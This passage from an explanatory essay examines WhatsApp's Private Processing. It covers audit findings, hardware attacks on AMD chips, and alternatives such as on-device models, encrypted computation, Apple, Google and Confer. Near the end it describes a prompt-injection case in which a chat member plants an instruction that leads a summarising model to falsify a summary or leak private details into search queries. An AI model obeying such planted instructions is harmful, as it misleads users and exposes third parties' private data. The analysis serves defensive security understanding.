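These weaknesses were worse in combination because the phones also accepted any genuine AMD chip, even one Meta had never owned. A dishonest engineer could have attacked a privately bought chip at leisure and then used the stolen key inside Meta's network.

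Meta fully fixed two more of the high-severity issues. The virtual machines had turned on the security mode of Nvidia's GPUs without checking any proof that the GPUs were genuine, so a device posing as a GPU could have collected users' data. The phones also didn't check which of Cloudflare's logs an approval came from, so they would have accepted an entry in a poorly guarded test log as if it were in the real one. The last two high-severity issues, which Meta has only partly resolved, concern the ownership of the chips and the difficulty of inspecting the software.

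Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could access user data while its servers processed it, or that the system kept the data afterwards. Trail of Bits concluded that trusted execution environments can make private AI features possible, but only with rigorous attention to detail. It attributed the flaws to how Meta had built and deployed the system, and saw nothing fundamentally wrong with the hardware approach. Engineers can fix such mistakes, but a mistake would expose users' messages just as much as a flaw in the approach itself would.

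Meta also hired NCC Group to examine the message summary service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and Brauchler, 2025) lists 21 issues, which brings the total for the two audits to 49, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. The two teams may have found some of the same problems.

The Trail of Bits audit covers the system as it was at the time. The auditors did not attempt physical attacks or review Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's log service or the chip makers' firmware. They also did not review the containers that now hold Meta's services, because these were still a plan in early 2025. They read the plan and warned that a program that broke out of its container could make the machine give phones false information about what it was running. They advised Meta to refuse any package that lacked proof of a log entry. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview*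 (2025) describes such a check in the current system. But Meta's weekly releases add about 50 versions a year that the audit did not cover, and the auditors recommended further reviews.

### Attacks on the chips themselves

AMD designed SEV-SNP, its protection for virtual machines, to stop a hostile hypervisor and anyone who only reads the memory chips. SEV-SNP doesn't protect against every attacker who can physically interfere with a running server, for example by disturbing its voltage or altering the encrypted contents of its memory.

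Researchers have attacked the security processors in two generations of AMD server chips, Zen 2 and Zen 3, by disturbing their voltage. The attack requires physical access to a chip but is cheap and repeatable. On Zen 3, it reveals the key that signs attestations, and anyone with that key can claim that any machine is running approved software. Updating the firmware doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can also derive the keys for later versions. Hess and colleagues noted that keys from compromised chips were freely available online and that AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. They advised Meta to use Zen 4 or later, for which nobody had published a comparable attack at the time.

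AMD disclosed a weakness, under a 2024 identifier, that involves memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. It undermines SEV-SNP's protection against altered data. AMD's attestation report has a field that shows whether the machine has completed a check for aliases. When the auditors examined Private Processing, neither the phone nor the virtual machine read that field.

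| Attack on AMD's protection | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage disturbance | Physical access to one Zen 2 or Zen 3 chip and cheap equipment | On Zen 3, keys for signing false attestations | Auditors advised newer chips and a list of authorised ones |
| Memory aliasing | Interference with the server's memory | A way around the protection against altered data | AMD's attestation reports whether the machine has checked for aliases |
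| False hardware tables | Control of the hypervisor | Access to the virtual machine's memory | AMD advised measuring the tables, and Meta now does |
| Power readings | Control of the host | Hints about secret data | AMD offers a setting that disables the readings, which Meta's software did not yet support in 2025 |

Intel's chips have had similar trouble. Trail of Bits cites recently published physical attacks on SGX and TDX, Intel's two isolation technologies, as well as on SEV-SNP. Unmitigated Risk notes that the attestation system still marked vulnerable machines as trusted months after researchers disclosed SGX flaws in 2022. A phone can't detect a weakness in a remote chip if the company that vouches for the chip doesn't act on it.

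Old firmware is harder to exclude than Meta's own faulty software, because raising the minimum version on Carla's phone requires an app update. Meta says it will consider turning off Private Processing and the features that use it if a flaw weakens the privacy guarantees and no fix is expected soon. That would be the right response, but it would depend on Meta's judgement while many people were using those features.

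Meta's main answer to stolen chip keys is a public record of the chips it has authorised. Researchers can search the record for chips whose keys are known to have leaked, but they can't tell whether a listed chip is in one of Meta's data centres. The auditors therefore suggested locked enclosures, numbered seals that show tampering, and switches that cut the power and erase the machine's credentials when someone opens the case. They also wanted outside inspectors to check the seals. Meta told them a future design would let phones verify the host machine cryptographically.

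### Gaps that Meta acknowledges

The main memory of Meta's servers is encrypted, but the memory inside the Nvidia H100 GPUs is not. The language model runs on these GPUs, so Carla's messages or data derived from them pass through the unencrypted memory. Meta argues that an attacker would struggle to tap this memory because it sits in the same package as the processor and transfers data very quickly. The GPU also locks its memory during events such as a reset, which makes leftover data harder to recover.

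Some models need several GPUs, and the links between them are unencrypted too. Meta relies partly on the speed of these links and on the lack of commercial equipment for eavesdropping on them. That may deter a dishonest technician, but an intelligence agency could build its own equipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links, and Meta says it is evaluating solutions as such hardware becomes available.

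AMD also excludes some side channels from its guarantee. A side channel reveals information indirectly, through something like timing or power use. For example, when Private Processing reads a message, software first splits the text into pieces and looks them up in a table, and the words determine which parts of the table it uses. The host can't read the memory directly, but it can observe in great detail which parts of the processor's cache are in use, and might be able to work out some of the text.

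The auditors did not try this attack, so they could not say how much an attacker would learn. They suggested that the phone itself could split the text and send only the resulting numbers. Meta replied that it would follow the research and continue to strengthen its systems. The issue was still unresolved in August 2025.

The promise that the machines don't keep requests is also weakened by an unresolved issue: at the time of the audit, the connection to them had no quantum-resistant key exchange. Someone who recorded Carla's encrypted request could decrypt it years later with a large quantum computer, even though Meta's machine had erased everything. Meta said it was working on an upgrade and considered such attacks unlikely because requests are anonymous. But an eavesdropper on Carla's home connection already knows the traffic is hers.

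### What outsiders can verify

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (April 2025) promised that independent researchers would be able to "continuously verify" the system's privacy and security. Approved researchers can get the programs and confirm that their fingerprints match the log, but they can't fully check that the programs match human-readable source code.

To check that a program matches its published source code, researchers would need reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the code gets a program that is identical to the last bit. Without them, researchers have to work backwards from machine code, as people already do with the WhatsApp app. Hess and colleagues warned that changing a single instruction in one program could be enough to create a backdoor. They thought that one Meta engineer could have inserted malicious code into the system they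 first saw, and that nobody, including Meta's own security staff, was likely to find it.

Meta has since automated its builds, recorded where each component comes from, and switched to the open-source vLLM software to run the model. These changes make it much harder for one employee to secretly add unauthorized code. They do less to help outsiders detect a change that the company has approved, because the complete system was still not reproducible when the auditors finished.

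Outsiders can check even less about the models and system prompts. The 2025 audit described a plan to show them to contracted reviewers who had signed confidentiality agreements. The October 2026 white paper says only that Meta maintains them internally.

A model can leak a little information even though it contains no program code. For example, Meta could train one to give unusually long answers whenever a request mentions a certain subject. The answers would be encrypted, but someone watching the network could see their length. The auditors rated this a low risk, and Meta agreed, pointing out that a sophisticated attack would reveal very little about people it could not identify. Meta had not disguised the length of the answers by the end of the audit.

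The fingerprints of models and prompts covered the contents of the files but not their names. If a package contained one set of instructions for short conversations and another for long ones, someone could have renamed the files so that the machine used the wrong set, without changing the fingerprint. Meta left this weakness unresolved too, relying on its internal reviews and the absence of code in these files.

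Because Cloudflare's log has no hash tree, Cloudflare and Meta could together show one researcher a suspicious entry and later give another researcher a clean history. The two would have to compare every entry to discover the difference. The auditors proposed linking each new entry to everything before it:

```
new log digest = SHA256(previous log digest, new entry)
```

A change to any old entry would then alter every digest after it, so two researchers with the same latest digest would know they had the same history. Meta replied that cheating already required two companies, and that later versions would replace trust in the log keeper with cryptographic proof. Its October 2026 white paper still describes a simple log.

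### Compared with what?

Portnoy and Klosowski, writing for EFF, doubt the companies' claim that trusted execution environments solve the problem of running AI on a server, and contrast it with the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption. They find AI features less worrying when all the computing happens on the user's device.

The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, likewise calls AI systems a fundamental risk to the confidentiality of encrypted messaging. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a summary of its argument, says the promises of confidential cloud computing are "built on shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It argues that people who want AI in their chats should at least run it on their own devices. The audit supports part of this criticism. Meta owns the servers, writes the app and the server software, and employs the people who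 guard the buildings. An outside attacker would have to gain each of those advantages separately.

*Meta AI's Incognito Chat* argues for the system by comparing it with ordinary chatbots. Court orders like the one in the New York Times case can expose intimate fragments of millions of conversations. People who fear this may not ask about a worrying symptom, and so miss helpful information. The article supports giving conversations with AI some of the legal protection that professional secrecy gives to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. It argues that the case for this is strongest when technical limits, not just a promise, restrict what the provider can read.

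Both sides can be right, because they compare Private Processing with different alternatives. If Carla was going to ask a chatbot about her own symptoms anyway, Private Processing is a large improvement. An ordinary provider's staff can read her question in a log, while Meta's staff would have to defeat the hardware or get hostile software past the checks, in either case while her request was being answered. But Amina's test result would otherwise have stayed on the phones of people in the group, so sending it to even a very well-protected server adds a risk for her and brings her no benefit. EFF's standard is the right one for features that read other people's messages, and a phone that can run the model itself meets it better than any server.

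### What a government could order

Meta has no archive of Carla's old requests to hand over, but investigators could demand Meta's and Fastly's records and combine them to connect her internet address to a particular request. They could also look for the summaries on her phone.

If a government ordered Meta to run server software that saved future requests, Meta could delay giving researchers a copy, but Cloudflare's log would still contain an unexplained entry for it. A backdoor disguised as an ordinary programming mistake would be more likely to go undetected, particularly while researchers can't rebuild the programs from source code.

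A government would probably find it easier to order a change to the WhatsApp app, which has the messages in plaintext before any of these protections apply. A version altered only for Carla would defeat both Private Processing and end-to-end encryption, so the app is a weaker point than the AI servers if a government can compel such an update. The auditors did not examine what would happen if an attacker distributed different versions of the app to different users.

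An order to AMD would not directly yield any messages, because AMD doesn't carry WhatsApp's traffic. But AMD could certify a false chip, which could then misreport its software as a version Cloudflare had already approved. The software log would show nothing unusual. If Meta also had to route requests to that machine, the government could read them. The false chip's certificate would need an entry in the public record of authorised chips, but outsiders could not distinguish it from the certificate of a new server. AMD could also supply firmware with a deliberate flaw, which would put its other customers at risk.

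Private Processing divides trust among Meta, Cloudflare, Fastly, AMD and Nvidia. This protects well against a dishonest employee or a hacker, who would have trouble compromising several companies at once. It protects less well against the United States government, because all five companies are American and a court or agency with sufficient legal powers could give orders to more than one of them. Another country might have no power over AMD or Cloudflare but could press Meta to withdraw the feature, as Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud protection from new users in Britain.

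## Other ways to keep an AI provider from reading

WhatsApp translates messages on the phone, without using Private Processing or any other AI server. In September 2025 it began rolling out a feature that lets people press on a message and choose a language. The phone downloads the language pack once.

### Models that run on the phone

Suppose a member of the patients' group writes in Spanish and Carla's phone translates the message. The phone has already decrypted it, so the translation model works on text the app was going to show her anyway. Whoever supplies the language pack can learn that her phone downloaded the Spanish pack, but not which messages it translated. Because the translation runs on her phone, there is no server for the phone to verify through attestation or for a court to search. Carla still has to trust the app and the phone, as she does for every other message.

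On-device models fit end-to-end encryption best because the message keeps the same endpoints. In *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*, Will Cathcart, then the head of WhatsApp, acknowledged that running everything on the phone would be ideal for privacy, but said that the benefits of AI models come from more and more computing power.

Memory is the tightest limit. A phone has to hold a model's parameters in memory while the model works, and engineers usually shrink each parameter to about 4 bits, or half a byte, at a small cost in accuracy. To write one token (a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word), the phone normally has to go through all the parameters once. That puts a ceiling on its speed:

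```
tokens per second ≤ memory speed / size of the model
```

The best phones of 2026 have 12 or 16 gigabytes of memory and can move roughly 75 gigabytes a second.

| Parameters | Memory needed at 4 bits each | Highest possible speed | Fits on a 12-gigabyte phone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 50 tokens a second | Yes |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 19 tokens a second | Barely, alongside other apps |
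| 70 billion | 35 GB | – | No |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | – | No |

The last row is realistic. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download in 2025, has a trillion parameters. It uses only some of them for each token, which makes it faster, but a computer still has to store them all.

A good phone could summarize Carla's 60 messages quickly. Apple reported in 2024 that its model of about 3 billion parameters took 0.6 milliseconds to process each input token on an iPhone 15 Pro and generated 30 tokens a second. If the messages come to 1,600 tokens, that phone would start writing after about a second and finish a 100-token summary about three seconds later.

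Making the summary good is harder. In tests that Apple published in June 2025, its on-device model scored 68% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and its server model scored 80%. On school maths problems in several languages, they scored 74% and 87%. Apple also acknowledged that its server model was behind larger ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the gap between a phone's model and the best server models was wider than the gap between Apple's two models.

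Exams don't measure how well a model summarises. Apple's phones summarise notifications on the device, and in December 2024 the BBC complained that a summary of its news alerts contained the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended summaries for news apps the following month. Larger models make such mistakes too, but a very small one has less knowledge to help it interpret a clipped headline or a group's private jokes.

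Many WhatsApp users have cheap phones with a fraction of the memory in the table. Meta presents Private Processing as a system for tasks that phones can't do well enough. That is a fair reason to offer processing on a server, but a weaker reason to use it for every user.

### Computing on encrypted text

Fully homomorphic encryption would let a server of any size do the work without seeing the words. The idea is easier to believe with numbers. Suppose Carla's phone wants a server to add 3 and 4, and has chosen 997 as its secret key. To encrypt a digit, the phone adds a small random multiple of 10 and a large random multiple of 997:

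```
3 becomes:     997 × 41 + 20 + 3 = 40,900
4 becomes:     997 × 58 + 10 + 4 = 57,840
server adds:   40,900 + 57,840   = 98,740
phone divides by 997:            remainder 37
last digit:                      7
```

The server has added 3 and 4 without learning either number or the answer. It can also multiply them. The product of the two encrypted numbers leaves a remainder of 322, which ends in 2, as 3 × 4 = 12 does.

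Each multiplication also makes the random padding grow, here from 20 and 10 to 320. If the server multiplies by the first encrypted number again, the padded result is 7,406, which is larger than the key. The phone then gets a remainder of 427 and reads off a 7, when the right answer is 6. Real systems have to shrink the padding repeatedly during a long calculation. This step is called bootstrapping, and it accounts for much of the computation. Real systems also need far bigger numbers, because anyone could guess a three-digit key.

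A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. It also uses other operations, such as picking the largest of several values, which the server has to approximate with long chains of additions and multiplications.

Secure multiparty computation avoids some of this by dividing the data among several servers. To add 12 and 30, Carla's phone could split 12 into 71, 85 and 56, and 30 into 44, 17 and 69, which add up to the original numbers when only the last two digits are kept. Each of three servers gets one part of each number and adds them the same way, which gives 15, 2 and 25, and the phone adds those to get 42. A single server sees only random numbers. Multiplying is harder because the servers have to exchange data at every step. The data also stays secret only if the servers don't pool their parts, and in some three-server designs, two of them together can read everything.

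Schneier on Security calls both methods "expensive, esoteric techniques", and published measurements support this. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) used multiparty computation to run LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, across three cloud servers, and took about five minutes to produce one token. A single data-centre GPU ordinarily produces dozens of tokens a second with a model that size. At PUMA's speed, Carla's 100-token summary would take more than eight hours, before allowing for the length of her request.

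Homomorphic encryption has been tried mostly on smaller models. In *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPUs to run a version of BERT, a 2018 model that classifies text but doesn't generate it. Processing one encrypted input took 37.3 seconds and 164 megabytes of traffic. Without encryption, a GPU needs a few milliseconds, and the text would take up a few kilobytes at most. An earlier interactive system had used about 370 times as much traffic as theirs, or some 60 gigabytes.

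Researchers keep making both methods faster, but both are still much too slow. Even if PUMA ran a hundred times faster, Carla would wait five minutes for her summary.

Homomorphic encryption can work for narrow tasks. Apple's Photos app has used it since 2024 to recognise landmarks. The phone turns the part of a picture that may show a landmark into a list of numbers, encrypts the list and sends it to Apple, whose server compares it with a database without decrypting it. The method suits this task because comparing lists of numbers takes mostly multiplication and addition. Apple switched the feature on by default, and some users objected that it had not asked them before sending data from their photos off the phone, even in encrypted form.

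### Apple's and Google's protected servers

Trusted hardware slows a model very little by comparison. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues, who work for a company that sells confidential computing, measured Nvidia's H100 GPU with its protection on and off. The protection slowed typical language-model requests by less than 10%. A company can therefore run a large model this way, but its users have to rely on the chips to keep their data private.

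Cathcart described WhatsApp's version as "a giant phone for AI and we don't have the passcode". The comparison also fits Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which came into use in October 2024 and was the best-known design of this kind before Meta's. But unlike a phone, which its owner carries, these servers stay in the building of the company that is supposed to be unable to read the data on them.

Apple builds its servers with its own chips, and they go through the same kind of checks at startup as an iPhone. An iPhone will only send a request to a server whose measured software appears in a public log. The phone encrypts each request for a small group of servers, chosen without knowledge of who is asking, and an outside relay hides the phone's internet address. The servers have no remote login and erase their working data when they restart.

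Apple discloses more about its software than Meta does. It promised to publish an image of every version it deploys, and it gives researchers a program for running those images on a Mac, along with source code for some security-critical parts. Meta makes its programs available only to researchers it considers eligible. Apple has also said more about how it guards against physical tampering. Staff photograph a server's components in high resolution before sealing the case and arming a switch that detects when it is opened, and an outside observer monitors the process. Meta's auditors recommended that it take similar measures.

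The drawback is that Apple makes the phone, chips, operating system and servers. Meta would need help from AMD or Cloudflare to forge a complete set of proofs. Apple's users have fewer companies that could be compromised, but no other company to rely on if Apple is dishonest or under orders.

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models and that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. This may narrow the gap in quality, because a company with well-protected servers no longer has to train the best model itself.

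Google introduced its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini on Google's AI chips (TPUs) and uses AMD's protection for some of the surrounding work. It began with two features for Pixel phones, one that suggests useful information from a person's messages and other apps, and one that summarises recordings.

NCC Group, which also reviewed WhatsApp's summaries, examined Google's system before its release. It found that the timing of traffic through the relay could, under certain conditions, reveal who had made a request. Google considered the risk low because the traffic of many users would obscure any one person's. NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the chance of exposing people's data unless the company as a whole decided to do it. The system is therefore hard for a rogue employee to abuse, but it protects users less against Google itself. The same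 reservation applies to Apple.

| | WhatsApp | Apple | Google | Confer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AMD processors, Nvidia GPUs | Apple's own chips | Google's TPUs, AMD processors | Confidential virtual machines |
| Published code | Programs for eligible researchers | Software images, some source code | Technical description and outside audit at launch | Source code for the server software |
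| Logging | Approved log lines and counts | Approved log entries and counts | No ordinary administrator access to the AI machines | Whatever the published software allows |
| Routing | Outside relay, though some features then connect directly | Outside relay | Outside relays | Users sign in to an account |
| Stored history | None on the AI servers | None on the AI servers | None after the request | Saved, encrypted with the user's key |

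### Confer, a chatbot with an encrypted history

Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, whose Signal protocol WhatsApp uses. Unlike the other three systems, it saves people's conversations, so it needs a key that the user can bring to a new device but that the company never receives. The key comes from a passkey, the kind of credential that WhatsApp also accepts for backups.

Most passkeys only prove to a website that the right person is signing in. Confer uses an extension called PRF, short for pseudo-random function, which lets a passkey produce a secret as well. In outline, the calculation is:

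```
root secret = PRF(secret inside the passkey, input from Confer)
chat keys   = derived on the device from the root secret
```

The same passkey and input always give the same root secret, but someone who knows only the input learns nothing about the secret. Suppose Carla signs up on her phone with a fingerprint and later opens Confer on her laptop. If her password manager has copied the passkey to the laptop, the laptop calculates the same root secret, and Confer doesn't have to pass any key between the two devices.

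Here is what happens when she asks about a worrying symptom:

1. Her laptop connects to a confidential virtual machine that runs the model, and checks its attestation against a public log of Confer's releases.
2. The laptop sends her question and any earlier messages the model needs.
3. The model answers over the same connection.
4. The laptop encrypts the conversation with her own key and stores it on Confer's servers.

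Confer thus uses two separate protections for text, one while the model is working and one afterwards. Lumo, a chatbot that the Swiss company Proton released in 2025, has only the second. It encrypts saved chats so that Proton can't open them, but its servers handle each new question in readable form while answering it, so users rely on Proton's promise not to log conversations.

If a court gave Confer the order that OpenAI received in the New York Times case, the company could preserve Carla's saved chats but not read them. Her history is still less safe than an Incognito Chat that leaves nothing behind. Unlike the keys in the double ratchet, the root secret doesn't change with every message, so a thief who gets her passkey can open everything she has saved. She also depends on the company that synchronises her passkeys.

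Some people couldn't sign in to Confer because their browser or password manager didn't support PRF passkeys. Confer later let them use a recovery code instead. The code also helps people who lose a device, but a written copy gives an attacker something else to steal.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* notes that people with the necessary knowledge can check Confer's code. Confer's builds are also meant to be reproducible, which the complete WhatsApp system was not when Meta's auditors finished. Reproducible builds make it much harder to hide a backdoor, provided someone compares the published source with the running program.

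The published code also has to be interpreted correctly. In *Confer*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, one user concluded that the published server program could forward requests to OpenAI or to Together AI, a company that hosts open models. If the live service did this, the text would leave the protected machine. The user's interpretation is unconfirmed, and even if it is correct, it doesn't show that the live service forwards requests. Programs that run open models on a company's own hardware commonly accept requests in OpenAI's format, so support for that format is weak evidence of forwarding.

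Confer has other weaknesses that WhatsApp's design addresses. People sign in to an account, so the service can know who is using it and when, even though it can't read the chats. Browser users also load its code from Confer's own site, and a malicious version of the page could copy the text before encrypting it. WhatsApp's web users face the same problem, but Code Verify gives them one way to check the page's code.

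Confer also offers a narrower choice of models. It has to run a model inside its protected machines, so it uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the parameters of their best models, and if Confer forwarded questions to them, they could read the questions. Open-weight models are far more capable than anything that fits on a phone, but Confer's customers can't choose Claude or the strongest version of ChatGPT.

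They also pay more. According to Techlomedia's *Signal founder launches Confer, a new AI assistant with strong privacy* (2026), the free version in January allowed 20 messages a day and five active chats with a basic model. Unlimited use with better models cost $34.99 a month, about 75% more than ChatGPT Plus at the time. Since the protection slows a GPU only slightly, the price probably has more to do with Confer being small and unable to make money from what people write.

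### What became of the plan for Meta AI

In March 2026 Marlinspike announced that Confer's technology would become part of Meta AI. It looked like a repeat of 2014, when WhatsApp adopted his encryption and brought it to hundreds of millions of people who would never have installed a specialist app.

Two months later Meta announced Incognito Chat. According to the launch text, the feature runs on Private Processing, which Meta had first described almost a year before the agreement with Marlinspike. Neither the launch text nor the article in which Cathcart explains the feature mentions Confer, although the article does say that another outside cryptographer, Matthew Green, advised Meta. Green was confident that Incognito Chat would keep conversations private from Meta.

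In its October 2026 white paper, Meta credits a start-up program from Google's Oak project and two open-source AI packages, vLLM and Llama Stack. Confer may have influenced the design in ways Meta hasn't described, but no public source identifies any part of Meta AI that came from it. The change is also much smaller than WhatsApp's 2016 switch to end-to-end encryption, because people have to choose Incognito Chat, and Meta can still read their ordinary conversations with Meta AI.

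Confer could still give WhatsApp a way to save chats privately. Cathcart said in May that WhatsApp might let people keep some or all of their Incognito Chats. To do that without gaining access to them, WhatsApp would need a key that stays with the user, and Confer already uses one.

Confer has continued as a separate service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* that Marlinspike was promoting it in an interview recorded in October. Marlinspike said people think of a chatbot as a friend but are really in "a huge group chat with many, many more people".

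### What the other AI companies offer

In that interview Marlinspike, who sells a competing product, also said that Claude and ChatGPT "are not operating private services", but that the big AI companies could build one. The point about ChatGPT is easy to confirm, because OpenAI could not have handed over 20 million chats if it had been unable to read them.

During its fight over those logs in November 2025, OpenAI wrote that its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on users' devices so that nobody else, including OpenAI, could read them. It gave no date and did not explain how the model would read the messages, which determines how much protection users would get. Encrypting the saved history would protect old chats, but protecting new questions would also require trusted hardware or one of the other methods.

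In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design study on how to run a model so that users' data and the model's parameters stay encrypted outside protected hardware. Anthropic did not announce a consumer version of Claude whose conversations it can't read.

The private modes of the main chatbots offer weaker protection. AI News reported after Incognito Chat's launch that Google kept temporary Gemini chats for up to 72 hours, OpenAI kept ChatGPT's for up to 30 days, and Anthropic kept Claude's for at least 30 days. A short retention period limits what a thief or a court can get, but the company can read the text until it is deleted. Google's approach is the most surprising of the three because it had already built protected servers for its phones.

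In May, *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* listed it as an open question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would follow Meta for at least some of their services. They could do so without publishing their models, as Meta does by logging only its models' fingerprints. The slowdown from the hardware would not be a strong reason to refuse either. The obstacles are more likely to be the ways these companies now use conversations they can read.

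When a phone's model can't handle a question, a protected server is the only method described here that is both fast enough to use and designed to keep the provider from reading the question.

| Approach | Who must be trusted | Model quality | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the phone | Makers of the app and phone | Good for translation and short texts, weaker on hard questions | Memory and battery | In everyday use |
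| Homomorphic encryption | Maker of the app, and the mathematics | Small models or narrow tasks | Thousands of times more computing for a language model | Used for simple lookups, experimental for chat |
| Multiparty computation | Maker of the app, and enough servers not to collude | 7 billion parameters in PUMA | Minutes per token in PUMA, with heavy traffic between servers | Experimental for chat |
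| Apple's servers | Apple for almost everything | Larger models than a phone can hold | Included with the device | In use since 2024 |
| Google's servers | Google and AMD, plus the relays for anonymity | Gemini models | Included with certain phones | In use since 2025 |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Meta's app, AMD, Nvidia and Cloudflare, plus Fastly for anonymity | Meta's server models | Free to users | In use since 2025 |
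| Confer | Confer's app, the chip makers and whoever stores the passkey | Open-weight server models | Limited free version, or $34.99 a month in January 2026 | Small independent service |
| Ordinary chatbot | The provider, and anyone who can hack or compel it | The best available | Free or by subscription | In everyday use |

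## What leaves the protected space when an AI searches, acts or remembers

A language model can answer only from its training data and the text it receives. If Carla asks WhatsApp's private chatbot for tonight's football score, a model sealed inside a confidential virtual machine can't provide it. Meta therefore lets some Private Processing features search the web, which requires some text to leave the protected machine.

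### A search query in plaintext

According to Meta's October 2026 white paper, the model first decides whether a question needs current information. If so, it writes a search query from the user's prompt and "relevant conversation context". The protected machine sends the query in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it on to a search company. The results return to the protected machine, where the model uses them to write its answer.

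Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. It doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and it designs the model and its instructions to put as little as possible into a search. Users can see the exact query and the sources in the chat and in the reports they can export. They can also turn web search off.

A short query can still reveal a lot. Suppose Carla opens an Incognito Chat and writes: "My friend Amina just tested positive for Huntington's. She lives in Norbridge. Who could counsel her this week?" The model might search for this:

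```
Huntington's disease genetic counselling this week Norbridge
```

The 60-character query contains no name, but someone who knows Norbridge could probably guess the family. Huntington's, an inherited brain disease, affects roughly one person in 10,000 in Europe, so if the town has 20,000 inhabitants, about two have the disease and a few more carry the gene. If the model then looks up buses from Amina's street to the clinic, the second query narrows it down further. Both queries pass through Meta's servers within seconds of each other.

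The limit of 100 characters per query keeps the model from sending out a whole conversation, but a diagnosis, a full name and a street address fit easily in one query. Five queries can hold about 80 words.

Carla would reveal more about herself if she searched on her own, because the search company would get her internet address and perhaps her account. In Meta's design, the search company receives the request from Meta. But Meta sees the query too, which isn't technically necessary, because the protected machine could encrypt the query for the search company and use Meta's servers only to carry it. Where a feature connects the phone directly to the protected machine, Meta could also try to use timing to match the user's internet address to a query.

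Researchers can look for the 100-character limit in the programs, but because the model and its instructions are private, they can't check how carefully the model leaves private details out of its queries. Carla can spot a query that reveals too much only after it has been sent. The app could ask for her approval first, though many people would soon approve queries without reading them.

### Text that the model mistakes for an instruction

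A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by putting instructions in the material. For example, a member of the patients' group could post a long message that includes an instruction for any AI summarising the chat to report that Thursday's meeting is off. If Carla's phone sends that message with the other 59, the model may follow the instruction. The attack can succeed even when the chips, the attestation and the software log all work correctly, because they protect the text from outsiders and the attacker is one of the people writing it.

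An attacker could use an injected instruction to try to extract private text, as well as to falsify a summary. Meta acknowledges this danger in its list of threats, but says an injection exposes nothing to outside parties because "Features built on Private Processing do not share any data with anyone else". Six pages later, Meta gives prompt injection as one of its reasons for allowing only five queries to a search company, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim.

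The claim holds for a feature that never searches, because only Carla gets the summary. It is too broad when web search is turned on, because an injected instruction could put Amina's name and test result into a query. That would defeat the purpose of sending queries without an identity.

However, whoever planted the instruction doesn't automatically receive the query. It goes to Meta and the search company, so a stranger would also need access to one of them. That would be hard for an ordinary criminal but much easier for a dishonest Meta employee who can read outgoing searches, the kind of insider Meta built Private Processing to keep out. The stated limits reduce how much can leak per prompt, but data can still leak this way.

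Meta has published a stricter standard of its own. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models. Until researchers can reliably detect it, Meta advises developers to let an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as returning text) have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes text from untrustworthy sources.
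- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. A private chat with web search seems to have all three, since the model reads web pages written by strangers, has access to what Carla has told it and sends out queries. Letting her view a query afterwards doesn't count as approval, because the query has already been sent.

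Meta could reply that its queries go only to search companies it has selected, but one of its own examples only partly supports that defence. In the example, a travel assistant satisfies the rule partly by opening only web addresses that trusted sources have returned. It may not visit addresses it constructs itself, and a search query is also text that the model constructs.

The rule also suggests a better design, in which an agent searches the web before it has any private data, permanently closes its outside connection, and only then reads the private messages. This would work if Carla wanted the latest treatment guidelines compared with what people in her group had written. It wouldn't help with her question about Norbridge, because the question itself is private.

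### Every service an agent uses is another recipient

Agents that do more than search are already in use. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduces Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls in a person's apps to book tickets or send emails. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, spread rapidly after its release in November 2025.

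Suppose Amina asks an agent to arrange her visit to a specialist, and the model runs on a perfectly protected server.

| What the agent does | Who receives information | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the appointment | The clinic | Her name, her contact details and the reason for the visit |
| Buys a train ticket | The rail company | Her name, route and time of travel |
| Reserves a room | The hotel | Her name and the dates |
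| Pays | Her bank | The amounts, and that one of them went to a specialist clinic |
| Tells Ben on WhatsApp | Ben | Her plans |

Only the last step can be end-to-end encrypted in the way WhatsApp messages are. The clinic needs readable text to make an appointment, and once it receives that text, its own security and the law govern what happens to it. Protecting the model's computation keeps the server's operator from reading how the agent planned the trip, but has no effect on the hotel's records.

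If Amina booked the trip herself, she would tell the same companies much the same things, but she would choose what to put in each form. An agent with details of her whole situation might tell the hotel more than she would, such as why she needs a late checkout. The operator could also learn about the bookings if the agent sent them through ordinary servers, as Private Processing does with searches. To prevent that, the agent would need an encrypted connection from inside the protected machine to each company. The operator would then see which companies the agent contacted but not what it told them.

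### Agents that read other apps

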